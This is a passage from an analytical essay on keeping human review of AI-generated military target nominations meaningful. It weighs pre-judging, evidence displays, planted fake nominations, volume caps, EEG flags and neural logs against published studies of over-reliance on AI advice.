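ARI accepts that time alone does not guarantee a real review, and that operators also need training, a good display and commanders who expect them to question the software. Its rule makes more sense for weapons that would otherwise fire immediately. With neural confirmation, the operator would also need a way to stop the shot.

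### Judging before the software's advice appears

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the software's have to change their minds to accept a different label. The trainee teachers who did this were less easily misled, but the protection depends on how sure people are of their first answer.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered reasoning questions and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, in 206 cases, they adopted its answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least confident and 35.9 per cent when they were most confident. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was correct. So a reviewer who has only guessed at what a blurred image shows will probably still accept the software's answer.

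The order of information also matters in online shopping, a much less serious setting. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when people saw them first, and much less after people had read the reviews themselves.

Judging an image before seeing the algorithm's label adds a second or two per nomination. Doing the same for a list like Lavender's would take far longer, because the officer would have to decide from the raw intelligence whether a man belonged to an armed group before seeing the man's rating. Reviewers would also still know that everything on the list is a nomination, so they could guess the label.

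The method mostly helps with perceptual errors. The EDPS describes a stricter version in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's answer. That doubles the work, and both people would still approve the school in Minab as a target if they relied on the same outdated map.

### Showing the evidence behind a nomination

A display can explain why the software chose a target, or it can give the reviewer something to check. Explanations have a mixed record. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* cites research in which they reduced over-reliance on AI, but also an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several aids, including questions meant to prompt reflection, and found that users still tended to follow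 the AI when it was wrong.

In the farmyard example, the software's explanation might cite long tubes on a flatbed truck. That description would be accurate, but it would make the wrong label more convincing.

Highlighting part of an image can also distract people from the rest. CASRA (2025), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a test of 112 trained airport screeners who used software that marks possible explosives in X-ray images. The screeners found fewer knives when the software marked a harmless area elsewhere in the bag. A box around the truck might similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from people standing nearby.

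A more useful screen would show reviewers where the nomination could be wrong. It could give the date of the latest photograph, when someone last confirmed how the building was used, and the software's second most likely label. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote code. The participants missed hidden faults but felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. If a building is nominated as a barracks, comparing it with the map is a generic check, whereas looking for a playground in a new photograph could show that the map is wrong.

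This repair can catch status errors only if someone collects the new photograph, which takes aircraft or satellites and analysts' time, and reviewers then use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing. Approval would then take as much work as refusal, though a hurried officer could paste in the same sentence every time. More detail may also affect trust more than accuracy. In *Black Box Warfare*, it closed the gap between soldiers' approval of strikes proposed by people and by software, but this doesn't show that the soldiers chose better targets.

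### Planted false nominations

An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people check. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have checked carefully and found the recommendations sound, or they may have accepted poor ones with little checking. Planting target nominations known to be wrong can show whether reviewers are checking carefully.

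Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, record whether the screener notices, and then reveal the fake. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags, and screeners' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items carried by undercover testers. The fakes are also meant to keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

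Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose similar tests for users of AI advice, including in militaries. They warn that drills could make staff anxious or lead them to reject good advice, and that a planted mistake could cause harm if nobody corrects it. On a target list, someone would have to remove every fake target that was approved before it reached the people planning strikes, since a fake with real coordinates could lead to an attack.

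Hunter and colleagues would allow drills for nuclear command only in a separate training environment. The same restriction would make sense for any target list connected to weapons, although officers may check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise.

### Two hundred nominations in an hour

Suppose an approver must clear 200 nominations in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. Ten are planted fakes showing harmless vehicles labelled as launchers. The approver accepts eight of the ten fakes and 184 of the other 190.

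Ten fakes are enough to show that an approver is missing far too many. If the approver normally missed only one fake in ten, the chance of missing eight or more would be less than one in two million. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, and even 44 per cent is poor. If 19 of the 190 real nominations are also wrong, and the approver misses them at the same rate as the fakes, about 15 wrong targets will be approved.

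The approver also spent more than three times the proposed five-second minimum on each nomination, so a rule based on time alone would not have exposed the problem.

The result doesn't show which of the 184 approvals were wrong, or why the approver missed the fakes. The approver may have trusted the software, run out of time or followed an order to adopt the list. Repeating the test with 50 nominations an hour would show whether time was the problem. If the approver caught more fakes at that slower pace, that would suggest the commander who set the original pace was responsible for the misses.

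The result also doesn't show whether approvers would catch status errors, because all ten fakes were perceptual. Someone who caught all ten might still approve a former barracks that is now a school. Testing for that would require fakes with an outdated record and a newer source that contradicts it. The organisers must also count refusals of sound nominations, since an approver who refused everything would catch all ten fakes.

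Ten fakes are also too few to rank one approver against another. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They relate reliability to the number of tests with this formula:

r₂ = kr₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Here r₁ is the known reliability, r₂ is the new reliability, and k is the number of tests in the new score divided by the number in the old one. With ten fakes instead of 100, k is 0.1 and the reliability falls to about 0.19. Buser and colleagues cite advice that scores with consequences for individuals should ideally have a reliability above 0.9. That would take nearly 390 fakes, or 39 such hours, assuming that approvers differ from each other about as much as airport screeners do.

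### Capping volume

Capping nominations at six an hour instead of 200 would give the approver ten minutes for each. This can help with both kinds of error, because the approver has time to study the picture and ask for information the software lacked.

The evidence for capping the number of targets an officer reviews is indirect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor attributes this partly to performance goals that rewarded volume over accuracy. Removing that pressure should help, but no experiment seems to have tested whether officers given fewer targets use the extra time to check them.

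The right cap also depends on more than the software's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but 29.6 per cent of the other's.

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany have instead considered making AI-assisted strikes lawful only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

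Under a cap, a military has to pass up valid targets unless it hires more reviewers. Commanders therefore have a reason to get around the cap, for instance by listing a whole row of buildings as one nomination.

### Using brain signals without letting them decide

The simplest fix is to use brain signals to flag possible targets for review rather than to confirm them. In the US Army's simulated patrol, such flags sped up the search for an armed figure with no significant change in accuracy, but participants did not have to judge anyone's legal status.

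A brain-signal flag can help the reviewer find a perceptual error, but it adds no information about status, and images that evoke no response may never reach the reviewer. Flagging also saves little time on a list where nearly every image looks like a target. An untested alternative, which might work better there, is to flag nominations that look unlike the others, such as a truck carrying pipes among launchers. This would use the brain's response to rare images to question approvals instead of granting them.

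Brain–computer interfaces could also monitor the person who approves targets. Gielas describes passive interfaces, which track attention, stress or fatigue without any effort from the wearer. If one soldier were overloaded, the system could pass decisions to a colleague under less stress. Gielas also mentions a possible ban on interfaces that directly control weapons. Such a ban would rule out neural confirmation but could leave monitoring legal.

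In the Army's analysis, the alpha rhythm grew stronger shortly before people missed targets, so EEG may be able to detect lapses in attention. An alert could then pause the list, but it would not identify wrong nominations. A fully attentive officer with an outdated map would still approve the strike on the school. The military would also need spare reviewers to take over, and false alarms would waste their time.

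Error-related potentials are a more specific signal: changes in the EEG that occur when a person makes a mistake or sees a machine make one. Gielas reports that researchers have used them to correct robots and AI systems, but that the methods are at an early stage. An approval system could check for this signal when the software's label appears and, if it detected one, hold the nomination for a second look.

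This could work only for errors that the person at least vaguely notices. A truck carrying pipes might evoke the response, but a school that looks like a barracks would not. The response can also be hard to distinguish from surprise at a correct label.

The drone simulation by Baker and colleagues gives a rough idea of the accuracy, though it used EEG recorded just before people answered and so did not test responses to a machine's errors. In dim light the classifier flagged fewer than half of the wrong answers, and its overall score implies that it also flagged roughly a third of the right ones. At the same rates, it would flag fewer than four of the eight approved fakes on the list of 200 and about 60 of the other approvals.

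Even that estimate is generous, because real approvers would also have to judge legal status, proportionality and unreliable intelligence.

### Neural logs as evidence

Gielas suggests that recordings of stress and mental workload could help investigators decide whether an action was "deliberate, informed, and voluntary". After a disputed strike, the recordings might help them tell an honest mistake from misconduct.

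A log could be useful if it showed that an operator was exhausted, because investigators would then have a reason to question the commander who set the pace. The EDPS warns that organisations often blame the person at the controls for failures that began elsewhere, and the log could protect the operator from such blame.

Measures of workload are weak evidence that an approval was deliberate. An officer can be calm and attentive while approving every name, or tired and stressed while checking one target properly. The measures also don't show whether the officer knew that a building was a school, or would have been punished for refusing. An approval can be informed and voluntary only if the officer knew such facts about the target and was free to refuse, and investigators would have to establish both by other means.

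Gielas acknowledges that continuous recording would intrude on soldiers' private mental states and could lead to unauthorised surveillance and coercion. Mantellassi and Madziwa say it is critical that soldiers give informed consent and be able to refuse neurotechnology. Consent means little if an officer who refuses to wear the cap loses the job. Commanders could also use the data to discriminate between soldiers, and attackers could steal it or insert false signals.

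A neural log could also make a careless process look rigorous. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safer than they are, much as companies use greenwashing to sound greener than they are. A military could go further and claim that brain data proved its officers were paying attention, even if the officers had nothing to check the targets against.

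An ordinary computer log would often be more useful than a recording of an officer's brain activity. It could record which footage the officer opened, whether the officer consulted a second source, and which fake targets, planted as a test, the officer refused.
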